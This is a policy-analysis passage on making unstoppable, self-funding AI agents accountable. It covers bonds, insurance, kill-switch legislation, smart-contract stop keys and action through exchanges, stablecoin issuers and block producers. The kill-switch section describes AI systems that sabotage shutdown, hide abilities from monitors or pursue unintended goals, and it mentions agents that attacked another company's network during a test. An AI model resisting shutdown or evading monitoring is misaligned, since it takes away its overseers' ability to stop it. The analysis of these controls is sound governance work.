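The four American states that have legislated against AI personhood have ruled out at least part of this approach. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's 2024 law has a longer list that includes plants, weather and bodies of water. A Utah court could not treat an ownerless agent as a person in the way Leibo and colleagues suggest.

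The bans less clearly block A-corps or Bayern's method, because the legal person in both is the company, not the software. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would prevent this use of companies by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors or managers. It would also make owners and users responsible for the harm AI causes.

These laws protect victims from a deployer who tries to blame a program, but they don't help victims when the deployer is dead or unknown. Those victims lose the agent as a possible defendant and get no one else to sue. Legislators could help them without making the agent a legal person, because neither a deposit nor an insurance policy requires that.

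### A bond locked before release

A bond is money that somebody sets aside to pay future claims. For an agent that nobody can halt, it might work like this:

1. Before the release, the deployer sends $2 million to a smart contract that neither the deployer nor the agent can empty.
2. A public record links the deposit to the agent's identifier.
3. A victim files a claim with evidence that this agent caused a loss.
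4. A tribunal named in the contract decides the claim and signs its decision.
5. The contract checks the signature and pays the victim.

A bond can pay for harm even if nobody finds the deployer. In the earlier example, a deployer with $200,000 could expect to pay $1,200 for an agent with a 2% chance of causing $10 million of harm. A $2 million bond raises the expected payment to 0.02 × $2 million, or $40,000, which is a fifth of the expected harm of $200,000.

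The bond also improves the incentives. Halving the chance of harm would now save $20,000 instead of $600. A stop key that limited the harm to $1 million would also save $20,000, where before it would have saved nothing. Hiding would not protect any of the bond.

But a deployer with $200,000 cannot put up $2 million, so investors or a specialist guarantor would have to provide most of it. They would have good reason to inspect the agent first, and might insist on a stop key. They would also want a return. If the money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, locking it up costs $80,000 a year, unless the contract can hold assets that pay interest. Many small deployers would find no backer, which is a loss if their agents are harmless, but a refusal may also be the first warning that an agent is too risky.

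### Who decides a claim

Ethereum already penalises wrongdoers automatically. Its validators deposit ether as a stake, and the network destroys part of a validator's stake if the validator signs two conflicting versions of the record. No judge is needed, because the two signatures prove the offence. Xu describes a similar arrangement for trade between agents, in which one agent deposits a payment, another submits cryptographic proof that it has finished a computation, and a smart contract checks the proof and pays.

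No such proof exists for most harm. A smart contract cannot be used to determine whether a post about a token was false, whether the buyers relied on it, or how a factory fire began. Somebody has to weigh the evidence, which gives them control of $2 million.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes sending disputes between agents to a "Judicial DAO" and taking stakes from agents that break the rules. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose token would run the system. Any tribunal that decides by token vote can be bought. If a majority of the votes costs $500,000 and the bond is $2 million, someone could profit by buying the votes and approving a false claim. The deployer could even do this through a friend to recover the bond before real victims apply. A court or an established arbitration body would be harder to buy, but the deployer has to name it before releasing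 the agent, and if that body lost its key, the money could be locked up for good.

Xu observes that agents start without assets and suggests that they stake their reputation instead, so that a default damages their record. This might reassure a business that deals with the agent regularly, but it pays nothing to the injured factory worker.

### When the bond runs out

If an agent with a $2 million bond caused $10 million of losses, settling claims in the order they arrived would pay the first victims to file in full and leave the rest with nothing. Maritime law instead collects the claims against a shipowner's limited fund and divides it in proportion. Under that approach, each victim of the agent would get 20 cents on the dollar, but they would have to wait until the deadline for claims had passed, and anyone who discovered a loss after that would get nothing.

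The agent would still be running, but it would have no bond. A register could cancel the agent's entry until somebody replaced the money, but the cancellation would matter only to businesses that check the register. A designer could instead build in a rule that sends a tenth of the agent's income to the bond until the bond is full again. The rule would keep working after the deployer died, provided that the agent could not receive income in another wallet.

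If nobody can halt an agent, there is also no obvious date to return the deposit. If the contract releases the money after five years, anyone harmed in the sixth year is unprotected. If it never releases the money, the bond is in effect a fee for launching the agent, and fewer people will pay it. The bond may also lose value. If the price of ether halved, a bond held in ether would cover only half as much in damages.

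### Compulsory insurance

Insurance needs much less money at the start, because one insurer can back many agents. An insurer that covered the agent in the example for up to $2 million would expect to pay $40,000 in claims, and would set the premium at that amount plus its costs and a margin for profit and error. It could offer a lower premium to a deployer who kept a stop key.

To set a premium, the insurer has to estimate the 2%. Car insurers rely on records of millions of drivers over many years, but self-funding agents have short records. Sealed hardware may also hide how an agent behaved before an accident, and an agent that switches models is no longer the one the insurer assessed. The insurer could use safety tests and reports of incidents involving similar agents, but these are a poor guide to an agent that changes its strategy to earn more.

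Agents may also fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents for $2 million each, and each has a 2% chance a year of a full claim. If they fail independently, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, costing $40 million. If they all run on one model with a hidden flaw, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe $2 billion in a single year. The average annual cost is the same, but in the second case the insurer could go bankrupt just when victims need to be paid.

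Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a business can no longer assume that its general liability policy covers an AI system's mistakes. But some companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured businesses against underperforming AI since 2018, and in 2025 a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, began to offer insurance for AI agents along with safety audits. These products suit a company that an insurer can identify and inspect, and that can change its system when the insurer asks.

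Such a policy does not easily fit an agent that no one can shut down. If the deployer stops paying the premium, the cover ends but the agent keeps running. The agent could pay the premium itself, though it would need something like an A-corp to be a party to the contract. Insurers also commonly refuse to cover a policyholder's deliberate wrongdoing, which could exclude an agent's fraud. A law on agents would need the rule that Britain applies to compulsory motor insurance, which lets victims collect even if the driver hit them on purpose.

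### Bonds and insurance in the four cases

The table shows how much victims can expect to recover with and without a $2 million bond, assuming the deployer stays liable for the rest. The chance of harm, its size and the chance of finding the deployer are the same as before. Backers provide the poor deployer's bond, and the rich deployer pays for it out of the $20 million.

| Case | Expected harm | Deployer with $200,000, no bond | Same deployer, with bond | Deployer with $20 million, no bond | Same deployer, with bond |
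|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| B | $200,000 | $4,000 | $44,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| C | $200,000 | $1,200 | $41,200 | $60,000 | $88,000 |
| D | $200,000 | $200 | $40,200 | $10,000 | $48,000 |

In case A, the bond covers all the harm because the stop key keeps the harm below $2 million. An insurance policy with the same limit would work as well, and insurers would find this agent the easiest to cover.

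For a poor deployer in case B, the bond multiplies the expected recovery by eleven, but victims would still bear more than three-quarters of the expected harm. The table also understates the risk to victims because it covers only one disaster, and the agent can cause another after the bond is used up.

A bond is especially useful in case C, because a deployer can post one without giving a name. An exchange could require a bond from every agent it deals with, without knowing who provided the money. This would protect people with honest reasons for anonymity better than a register of names does, but victims could recover no more than the bond unless somebody found the deployer. A rich deployer would still gain by hiding, because the expected payment falls from $200,000 in case B to $88,000 in case C.

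The figures for case D assume that the deployer has chosen to post a bond, because no business can demand one. Some deployers might post one to win users' trust, which is the reason many of them give for surrendering control, but those who expect their agents to cause harm will not. A public fund could compensate their victims, much as the Motor Insurers' Bureau collects money from British motor insurers and pays people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers. Without such a fund, the only money is in the agent's wallet, which no court can seize even though its balance is public on the blockchain.

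## Requiring a kill switch

A bond can pay an agent's victims, but the agent keeps running after the money has gone. Lawmakers in the United States and the EU have tried a more direct approach, which is to require that somebody can always stop a dangerous system. The usual name for this is a "kill switch", and people use it for three different powers:

- A company that runs an AI model can close a customer's account or turn the model off on its own computers.
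- The holder of a stop key can pause or change a smart contract that has a stop function.
- A government can order the company or the key holder to act.

An order can be very effective against a company that runs its own model, though it is useless against the Leeds engineer, who cannot obey it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's objection, published on the legal site Lawfare, that no coherent legal framework governs when officials may use such a power or by what standard.

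### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that would supply such a framework. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would run the scheme through its cybersecurity agency. It would cover a company only if all of these are true:

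1. The company operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that includes one.
2. It offers that system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
3. It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill's text supports the reading in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) that both thresholds must be met, although FindLaw, a legal information site, joins them with "or". Requiring both would exempt a start-up that spent $150 million on training and earned $40 million. DHS would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, so the exemption might not last.

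Companies that meet the definition would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access to it, and suspend a particular account or pattern of use. Some businesses already sell tools for the narrower kinds of shutdown. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a single agent or a company's whole account. DHS would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version.

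DHS could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events would count, provided that it happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
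- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Supporters have described a wider power than the bill grants. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the campaigner Brad Carson praises the bill for letting the government act on a credible risk of catastrophe. Under the bill, a credible risk is relevant to the graduated measures that DHS may require companies to prepare, but an emergency order has to wait for an incident. The wait might be short, because the bill's definition of loss of control does not require anyone to have been hurt.

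That definition would still be awkward to apply to something like the Leeds agent. The engineer wanted the agent to make a profit, and it did so in a way the engineer never intended. If its goal was profit, DHS could not easily call this a loss of control, and losses of £300,000 are far below the damage threshold.

The bill may also not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that the test was over once the agents had reached another company's network. It would have more trouble with the unreleased model, because the bill applies to technology that a company offers to others. Lieu's office nevertheless presents the bill as an answer to that attack. Congress could resolve the doubt by making the bill cover any harm to an outsider, wherever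 the system was running when the harm began.

A company that received an order would have to obey it as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If DHS did not reply within five days, the request would be considered denied, and the company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the maximum emergency rate, a company with $500 million of revenue from its model would owe that full amount after 25 days.

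Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The bill does name the official who decides, but it is much vaguer about when using the switch would be justified. Industry safety frameworks offer little help with that question. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds in them for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

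Some people want the government to have this power because companies may be slow. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that a developer who noticed a serious problem in a rival's system might need hours or days to reach the right people, and that a regulator might have to stop several companies at once. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), takes the opposite view. Stopping a model could be dangerous if hospitals or power companies depend on it when the order arrives. The bill would make DHS consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and would let it require companies to prepare backup systems.

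In late November 2026 the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists twelve cosponsors from both parties. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it.

### Copies on other people's computers

The bill would probably not cover a company that only publishes a model's weights for download, because the company is supplying a file, not a hosted service. The case is harder if the company also earns $500 million by running the model for customers. It would then have to be able to shut down the "covered technology", and the text does not limit this requirement to the copies that the company controls.

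The requirement could mean that the company needs an off switch only for its own servers, or that it needs one for every copy of the model. No company can recall weights that strangers have already downloaded, so the broader reading would effectively bar the largest companies from publishing their weights. The bill largely leaves the choice to DHS, which would have to consider how companies make weights available whenever it updated the definitions.

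Lieu seems to have mainly closed models in mind, since he argues that the bill is urgent because of what "advanced closed-weight models" are already doing (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that companies soon adopted Chinese open-weight models that can be run on their own systems without a cloud provider and have hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos.

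The bill does not cover the deployer of an ordinary agent either. The Leeds engineer earned far less than $500 million and did not offer the agent to anyone. But DHS could order the company behind a closed model to suspend the agent's account. That would interrupt an agent that depended on the model, no matter who had released the agent or where the rest of its program was running.

Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that researchers have written a great deal about preventing loss of control and very little about what to do afterwards. His framework for responding to it has one part for containing and neutralising a system that is already loose and another for making society more resilient to such a system. The bill would help with containment only while a company still runs the model that the loose system uses.

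### California's second attempt

SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. According to the summary on the legislative database LegiPlex, they would have needed this ability before training began. The final text defined a full shutdown as ending the training of the model and the operation of any copy or derivative that the developer controlled. Developers could therefore have complied and still published their weights, but the duty would not have covered copies that other people controlled.

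Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. R Street Institute's *California’s AI Contradiction* quotes his view that regulation needed "empirical evidence and science", and his complaint that the bill applied strict standards to even basic functions. A narrower law in 2025 made large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but did not require them to keep an off switch.

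Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026, after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and private companies. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that his order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms, according to *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026). Four outside experts advised the agencies, including Gillian Hadfield, who has proposed registering AI agents.

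California published the recommendations on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and a duty on companies to prepare verified shutdown plans. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would use the power if a company refused to contain its own system. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

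Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut their models down. This is a useful addition to the federal approach, which provides for an audit after an emergency order but no drill beforehand. A shutdown plan that nobody has practised may fail for ordinary reasons, such as a missing password or an employee on holiday.

None of this is binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Congress could limit what they achieve. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill, would as first written stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting, but that one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping more protective state laws.

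### Two European stop requirements

The EU's AI Act applies its stop requirement according to what a system is used for, regardless of the company's size. Under Article 14, suppliers must design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or halt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the control of critical infrastructure. The system must stop in a safe state, so a robot arm holding a heavy load may have to lower it first. A supplier that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

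An agent that nobody could halt would fail this test, so no company could lawfully sell one in the EU for choosing between job applicants. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed during 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. The Act's list does not include trading tokens with one's own money.

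Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, requires smart contracts to have a mechanism that can end or interrupt their operation, mainly to prevent accidental transactions. But it covers only smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data, such as one that pays a farmer each time an insurer downloads readings from the farmer's tractor. The duty falls on the vendor of the application or, if there is no vendor, on a person whose business involves deploying such contracts for others. The responsible party must check that the contract complies and sign a declaration that it does.

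Article 36 requires a stop function and makes no exception for immutable contracts. A vendor cannot add the function to such a contract later, so the vendor has to build it in from the start or replace the contract. The article does not specify who must hold the stop key, so a vendor could divide it among several independent people. A hobbyist who publishes a contract for anyone to use, outside any trade or business, has no duty under the article.

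In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of a package of simplifications called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament and the member states have to approve the change before it takes effect. Deleting the article would make little difference to trading agents, which it never covered.

| Measure | Who must be able to stop what | Legal status | Why the Leeds engineer falls outside it |
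|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies, the models they run for others | Bill in a House committee | Far too little revenue; no customers |
| California's recommendations | Developers, their large AI systems | No legislation yet | Did not develop a large model |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers, their high-risk AI systems | Law, with a postponed start | Trading is not a listed use |
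| Data Act, Article 36 | Businesses, smart contracts for sharing data | Law; Commission has proposed deletion | The agent does not carry out data-sharing agreements |

The engineer also lives outside the EU and the United States, but the last column would be the same if they lived in Lyon or San Francisco. To cover the engineer, a rule would have to apply to anyone who releases an agent with its own money and keys, whatever the agent's size or purpose.

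### How a smart contract can be stopped

Such a rule would require a stop function that works after the release. The simplest is a pause, for which the contract stores a yes-or-no setting that each important function checks before it does anything else. When the key holder changes the setting to "paused", the contract rejects new transactions. An upgrade power is broader, because its holder can replace the code.

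Neither function turns off an AI model, which runs on ordinary hardware. But if an agent keeps its money in a smart contract instead of an ordinary wallet, a pause would freeze its spending. The Leeds agent would have to stop trading at once and could not pay its next computing bill. A designer could also make the agent's program check the pause setting before each action, and use sealed hardware to prove to outsiders that the check is there.

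A stop key also creates risks. Whoever steals an upgrade key can install code that sends them all the money. In February 2025, thieves tricked staff at the exchange Bybit into approving a change to the code of one of its wallets and took about $1.5 billion. A trusted key holder may also abuse the key, for instance by betting that a token's price will fall and then pausing the contract that people use to trade it.

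Dividing control of the switch among several people reduces both risks. Suppose seven people each hold a key, any four keys can trigger the shutdown, and each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, a thief has about a 0.02% chance of getting four keys in a year, compared with 5% if one person holds the only key. Sharing also helps in an emergency. If each holder independently has an 80% chance of answering within an hour, the chance that at least four answer is about 97%, compared with 80% for a single holder.

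It matters a great deal that the key holders are independent. The Axie Infinity thieves, whose money later passed through Tornado Cash, needed five of nine keys to approve withdrawals. One company held four of them and still had an old permission to sign with a fifth, so breaking into that company was enough. Holders may also die or lose their keys over time. If each of the seven has an even chance of doing so within twenty years, and nobody replaces them, there is only an even chance that at least four will be left.

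Courts can compel key holders too. In February 2023 the High Court in London ordered Oasis, a company that ran a decentralized finance website, to help recover cryptocurrency that a hacker had stolen a year earlier. The hacker had put some of the money into smart contracts managed through Oasis. The holders of Oasis's shared key were able to change the relevant contract and move the money to a court-approved wallet.

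Theft victims may see this as the purpose of a stop key, but it also showed other users that somebody could reach money they had thought was theirs alone. A government with less respect for the law could use the same power against a charity or a newspaper, and a kidnapper could try to use it against everybody.

The amount of damage depends on what the key can do. A key that can only pause new transactions, while leaving users free to withdraw their deposits, gives a thief or kidnapper almost nothing to take. Pausing an agent at a bad moment can still cause losses, but the holders can lift the pause. An upgrade key is more useful for repairing a faulty agent but much more dangerous in the wrong hands, so it makes sense to require more signatures for an upgrade than for a pause.

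### Laws that reward giving up control

Other legislation gives developers a reason not to keep a key. Tom Emmer has promoted the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act in the House, and Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced it in the Senate in January 2026. It would establish that developers are not money transmitters, and do not need money transmitter licences, if they have neither the legal right nor the "unilateral and independent ability" to control or carry out transactions with users' assets.

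The CLARITY Act, a much larger bill on cryptocurrency markets, contains a similar exemption. It would also exempt some decentralized finance activities, such as publishing and maintaining software, from the main rules for exchanges and brokers, but regulators could still act against fraud. The House passed the bill in July 2025, and the Senate Banking Committee approved its own version in May 2026.

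Policy has moved in the same direction without new statutes. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, a senior US Justice Department official, announced that the department would not bring new charges of unlicensed money transmission against developers of truly decentralized software that never takes custody of users' money, unless they had criminal intent. A recital in the EU's main cryptocurrency regulation excludes fully decentralized services that have no intermediary from its scope. As the Lyon example showed, an EU manufacturer who can no longer update a product has an extra defence against liability for later defects.

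Governments license money transmitters largely because a business that holds customers' money might lose it, steal it or launder it for others. A developer who cannot touch the money poses less of that risk, so there is good reason to exempt such developers from licensing. But the exemptions don't address harm to outsiders such as the burned factory worker.

A deployer can have a strong incentive to destroy a stop key even when the key is plainly worth having. In the earlier example, a key prevented an average of £60,000 of harm a year and cost £2,000 a year to store. If keeping it also made the deployer a regulated financial business, at a cost of £150,000 a year, even a deployer who expected to pay for all the harm would save £92,000 a year by destroying the key.

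The conflict is limited, because the American exemptions concern financial regulation and would not excuse a developer from paying for negligence. They also matter most for agents that handle other people's money. The Leeds agent traded only its own money, so the engineer probably needed no money-transmission licence, with or without a key. Still, a developer choosing a design may not know how courts will interpret "control" in each of these laws, so the safest legal advice will often be to keep no control over the agent.

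### Keeping a switch without keeping control

The wording of the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act leaves some room for a compromise. If pausing an agent requires four of seven independent people, none of them has a "unilateral" ability to pause it, so the developer could be one of the seven and arguably keep the exemption. This would not work if the other six were the developer's employees, and a court should look at who really makes the decision.

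The law is less clear on whether one person could hold a key that can only pause transactions. Stopping a transaction is arguably a way to control it, even though it differs from carrying one out. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the power to halt new transactions is not control as long as users can still withdraw their money. Developers could then keep a limited stop key without becoming financial businesses. Kill-switch rules could require the same limited key, so that one design would satisfy both laws.

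Some supporters of immutable software would reject even this, because a government could pressure whoever controls the pause. Their objection is reasonable for software that only moves its users' own money at their request. It is weaker for a self-funding agent, which chooses its own actions and can hurt people who never agreed to deal with it. It would also be fairer to place the duty on whoever starts an agent than on everyone who publishes code, particularly in the United States, where courts have treated source code as speech.

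MakerDAO, a lending system on Ethereum, discouraged abuse in another way. Its token holders could trigger an emergency shutdown by together permanently giving up a large number of tokens, originally 50,000. The loss gave them a reason not to do so lightly, and no official or company had to be trusted with a key. But this kind of rule favours people with a stake in the system. If an agent starts a factory fire, a burned worker who owns no tokens can't trigger the shutdown, and the people who do own them may be making money from the agent.

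An agent could also stop by default. For example, its permission to spend money might expire every month unless somebody renewed it. In the earlier example, an agent did £1.2 million of damage after people noticed the problem. If that damage came evenly over a year, monthly expiry would limit it to £50,000 on average. Expiry would therefore prevent about £57,500 of expected harm a year, almost as much as the £60,000 that an immediate stop key would prevent.

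Like an expiring registration, this works when the deployer has died or disappeared, but it stops the agent itself. However, a harmless agent may also stop because its deployer is in hospital, possibly while other people are relying on it. Several people could share the job of renewal, and a warning period would give users time to withdraw their money.

All these designs depend on the deployer's cooperation. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested AI chips that would work only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would cut off the computing, which could stop an agent without the deployer's cooperation, or even without anyone identifying the deployer. Licensing would also give whoever issued the licences power over every lawful program on those chips, and it would not affect the chips that people already own. A power that broad needs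 much stricter rules and quicker appeals than the AI Kill Switch Act offers.

### Kill-switch rules in the four cases

A kill-switch rule is most useful before an agent is released. In case A, the deployer has already done what the rule requires, and a government order would ensure that the key was used. The remaining problems are noticing the harm and reaching the key holder in time, so practice drills and a 48-hour reporting deadline are worth having.

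By the time an agent is in case B, the rule has failed. A fine of $20 million a day cannot make the Leeds engineer do the impossible, though the threat of one might have persuaded the engineer to build a stop key. If ten deployers each run an agent with an expected harm of $200,000 without a key and $20,000 with one, and six of them obey the rule, total expected harm falls from $2 million to $920,000. The real fall would probably be smaller, because the deployers most willing to obey are likely to be the careful ones.

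No one can enforce the rule directly against the unknown deployer in case C, who has no reason to fear a penalty. But if the agent uses a large company's closed model, DHS could order the company to suspend the agent's account after a covered incident. Businesses that deal with agents could also ask for proof of a stop function before serving them, which would give even an anonymous deployer a reason to include one.

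In case D there is nobody to receive an order and no business to ask for proof. The agent will stop only if its deployer chose to give it a limit, such as a monthly renewal, or if a government could act through the hardware. Some anonymous deployers might set a limit, since a person can want privacy without wanting to cause a disaster, but those who release an agent to do harm will not set one.

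## Acting through the services an agent depends on

The Leeds engineer cannot stop the trading agent, but the agent has to rent computers, query an AI model, post its false news and sell its tokens. Many of these steps involve an intermediary that a court can reach even when nobody can find the deployer and nobody holds a stop key. The law can require intermediaries to deny an agent service, freeze its money or report what it does.

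### What each intermediary can do

| Intermediary | What it can do | Legal basis | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze its coins in a particular wallet | Court orders, sanctions, US stablecoin law | Who controls the wallet and why |
| Exchange | Freeze an account, refuse trades, name the customer | Money-laundering rules, court orders | Whether the customer is a front for somebody else |
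| Computing provider | Close an account or cut the power | Its own contract, court orders | Anything inside sealed hardware |
| Model provider | Ban an account | Its own contract, court orders | Copies of open-weight models on other people's machines |
| Website or social media platform | Remove posts, pages and accounts | Its own terms, court orders, EU platform law | The agent's wallet and machines |
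| Block producer | Leave out a transaction | Sanctions, though their reach is unclear | Who is paying whom, and for what |

Stablecoin issuers can act fastest, because the smart contracts behind their coins usually include a function for freezing a wallet. Circle, which issues USDC, froze about $75,000 on the day the US Treasury blacklisted Tornado Cash. Some issuers can also cancel stolen coins and issue new ones to the victims. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law due to take effect by January 2027, requires issuers to be able to do these things when lawfully ordered to. An agent can avoid this risk by holding ether, which no company can freeze, but the value of its savings then rises and falls with the price of ether.

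Exchanges hold their customers' coins and have to check who those customers are. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an insurer had paid a hacker a ransom of about $950,000 in bitcoin, and investigators traced most of it to an account at the exchange Bitfinex. The High Court in London froze the coins even though nobody knew the hacker's name. The Leeds buyers could ask for a similar order if the agent's coins reached an exchange, and the frozen coins could later compensate them.

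Computing and model providers mostly act under their own contracts, which typically let them close an account for fraud without waiting for a court. A company that runs a closed model sees every request and might notice the Leeds agent drafting false news. But the agent may not be its direct customer. Qu and colleagues point to OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models and accepts cryptocurrency, so an agent can buy answers without a bank account.

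The law puts more pressure on platforms in Europe than in the United States. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that ignores a precise notice about illegal content can lose its protection from liability for that content. In the United States, a 1996 law, Section 230, shields platforms from most claims over what their users post, so a platform can remove the agent's false news but usually doesn't have to.

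### What the Tornado Cash sanctions did

The sanctions on Tornado Cash, which lasted from August 2022 to March 2025, are the best available test of this approach. Nobody could change the mixer's pools, so the sanctions could work only through the people and businesses around them.

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses Ethereum's public records from January 2020 to December 2023 to compare the mixer's use before and after the sanctions. Average weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined fall of roughly 72%. The number of new wallets making deposits each week fell by about three-quarters. The market value of TORN, the mixer's voting token, dropped by 60% within days.

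Much of the fall probably happened because the main Tornado Cash websites went offline, so users needed more skill to reach the pools, and because some exchanges began blocking transactions involving the listed addresses.

Block producers, which on Ethereum are builders and proposers, reacted more slowly. Builders choose pending transactions and assemble them into blocks. Proposers, the validators whose turn it is, pick which block to add to the record. A proposer normally sees who built a block and how much it pays, but not its contents.

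At first, many large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. On 17 August 2023, a trial judge upheld the sanctions, though an appeals court later reversed the ruling. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun leaving out Tornado Cash transactions. Of the large builders that Brownworth and colleagues followed, Titan Builder then handled nearly all the transactions that remained. The Treasury had never made clear whether including a transaction in a block broke the sanctions, so the timing suggests that some builders had been waiting to learn what the law required.

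The refusals did not stop the mixer, because a transaction needs only one willing builder and a proposer who accepts the block. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If a random 89% of blocks exclude a transaction, it waits an average of nine blocks, or just under two minutes. At 99%, the average wait is about 20 minutes. Such delays would hardly affect an agent that pays its rent once a day, though they might ruin a fast trading strategy.

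*How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that the two largest proposers, which together proposed about 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. Other proposers never accepted one, so refusing was clearly practical. Money does not explain the difference, because blocks with the mixer's transactions paid lower fees on average. The post concludes that some large operators value openness for its own sake.

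This evidence contradicts Hu and Rong's claim in *Sovereign Agents* that a validator who refused particular transactions would break the network's rules and face penalties. Many builders and proposers did refuse, and Ethereum's rules did not penalise them. Ethereum's developers have since proposed a change, FOCIL, that would let groups of validators force pending transactions into a block. Refusals by builders would then matter much less.

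Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, tracked the mixer on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon until June 2025. They report that activity on each blockchain fell by more than 90% within a month of the sanctions. That probably overstates the fall on Ethereum. They put the average there before the sanctions at more than 3,800 deposits a week, which would total over 500,000, but they count only about 202,000 for the whole study period. The weekly figure looks like a peak, and the New York Fed's 72% is a safer estimate of the lasting change.

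The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. This matters because a mixer hides its users better when its pools are full. In the New York Fed study, Brownworth and colleagues found that average balances rose in every ether pool except the largest. Cristodaro and colleagues found that the Ethereum pools together lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months. The New York Fed averages for the earlier period include early 2020, when the mixer was new, so later balances look higher by comparison. But Brownworth and colleagues also report that balances had returned to about their earlier peaks by late 2023, which directly conflicts with the other study.

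Cristodaro and colleagues found no clear recovery after the sanctions ended, although they had only three months of data. By then, many users had left, and those who remained had fewer others to hide among. The researchers had no similar, unsanctioned mixer for comparison, so some of the fall might have happened without the sanctions. They also could not tell how many users had moved to other ways of hiding money.

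A trading agent would probably be less vulnerable than a mixer, because it can make money without attracting many users. Spore.fun's agents are more like a mixer, because they depend on people buying their tokens. If exchanges refused to list the tokens and websites stopped displaying them, the agents could lose most of their income even though their code kept running.

### Two networks that intervened together

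Refusing a transaction leaves the money where it is. In rare cases, the people who run a blockchain have gone further and taken back stolen money.

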